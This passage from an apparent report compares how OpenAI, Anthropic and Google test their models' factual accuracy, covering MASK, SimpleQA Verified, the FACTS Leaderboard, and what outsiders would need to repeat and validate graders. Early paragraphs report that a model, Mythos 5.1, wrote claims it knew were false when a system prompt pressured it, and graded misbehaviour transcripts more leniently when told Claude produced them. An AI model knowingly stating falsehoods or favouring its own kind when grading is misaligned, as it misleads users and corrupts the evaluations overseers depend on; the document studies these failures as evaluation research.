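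Another of Anthropic's tests, MASK, compares what a model writes under pressure with the beliefs it has stated, so it needs no outside reference but cannot detect sincere mistakes. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt steered it that way, it was more likely to write claims it had recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked.

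Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for bias as a grader. The model graded transcripts of bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. The transcripts showed problems such as misleading output and unauthorised actions, so the result may not apply to fact-checking. A similar test would be useful for OpenAI's factual graders, because the only one OpenAI names is an OpenAI model that graded OpenAI models.

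Google's main factuality results come from benchmarks it developed itself. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.1% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google built this test, but its questions have fixed answers and other organisations can run it.

Gemini 3 Pro also came first in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, with an average of 68.8% over four tests. One test checks long answers against a document supplied with the question, and another gives the model a search tool. Google keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. It also reports scores with margins of error, such as 69.0% ± 2.1 for Gemini 3 Pro on the test with supplied documents.

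Google's model cards contain less about factual accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) doesn't list it among the tested areas. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the 3.7 card for its evaluation approach and known limitations.

The next table compares the developers' main factual tests.

| Test | What the grader checks against | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, everyday prompts | The web | Error rates, agreement with people |
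| OpenAI, LongFact and FActScore | The web | Source of the prompts, grading instructions, name of the grader |
| OpenAI, flagged conversations | The flagged error and presumably the web | A description of the sample |
| Anthropic, AA-Omniscience | A fixed key | The public questions |
| Google DeepMind, SimpleQA Verified | A fixed key | The questions |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard*, supplied documents | The document | Some of the questions, margins of error |

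### What a reader would need to repeat a test

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests on everyday or flagged conversations, because the conversations are private. They can come closest to repeating the LongFact and FActScore tests, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, the exact version of o3, the details of its browsing tool or the rule for counting "unsure" claims. The search tool alone can greatly affect the results, as it did for SAGE.

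To repeat a measurement, a reader would need to know the prompts, the tested model's version and reasoning effort, and whether the model could browse. The reader would also need the grader's exact version, instructions and search tool. The developer should also publish saved copies of the pages the grader read and a list of claims with their verdicts and sources.

Repeating the measurement would show only whether the grader gives the same result again. To find out whether the result is right, people would have to check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected claims. Suppose the grader rejects 4.5% of all claims. People check 300 of the claims it accepted and find that 9 are wrong, then check 100 that it rejected and find that 80 are wrong. The estimated true error rate is

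0.955 × 0.03 + 0.045 × 0.80 ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5% instead of 4.5%. Only 3% of the accepted claims are wrong, but they make up about 44% of all the wrong claims, so the grader's false acceptance rate is 44%. Its false rejection rate is about 1%. The developer would need to repeat this check for each model it compares.

If the conversations must stay private, an independent body could check the samples under a confidentiality agreement, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for hazardous tests. The developer could also run the same grader on public prompts and publish every verdict, so anyone could look for the grader's mistakes.
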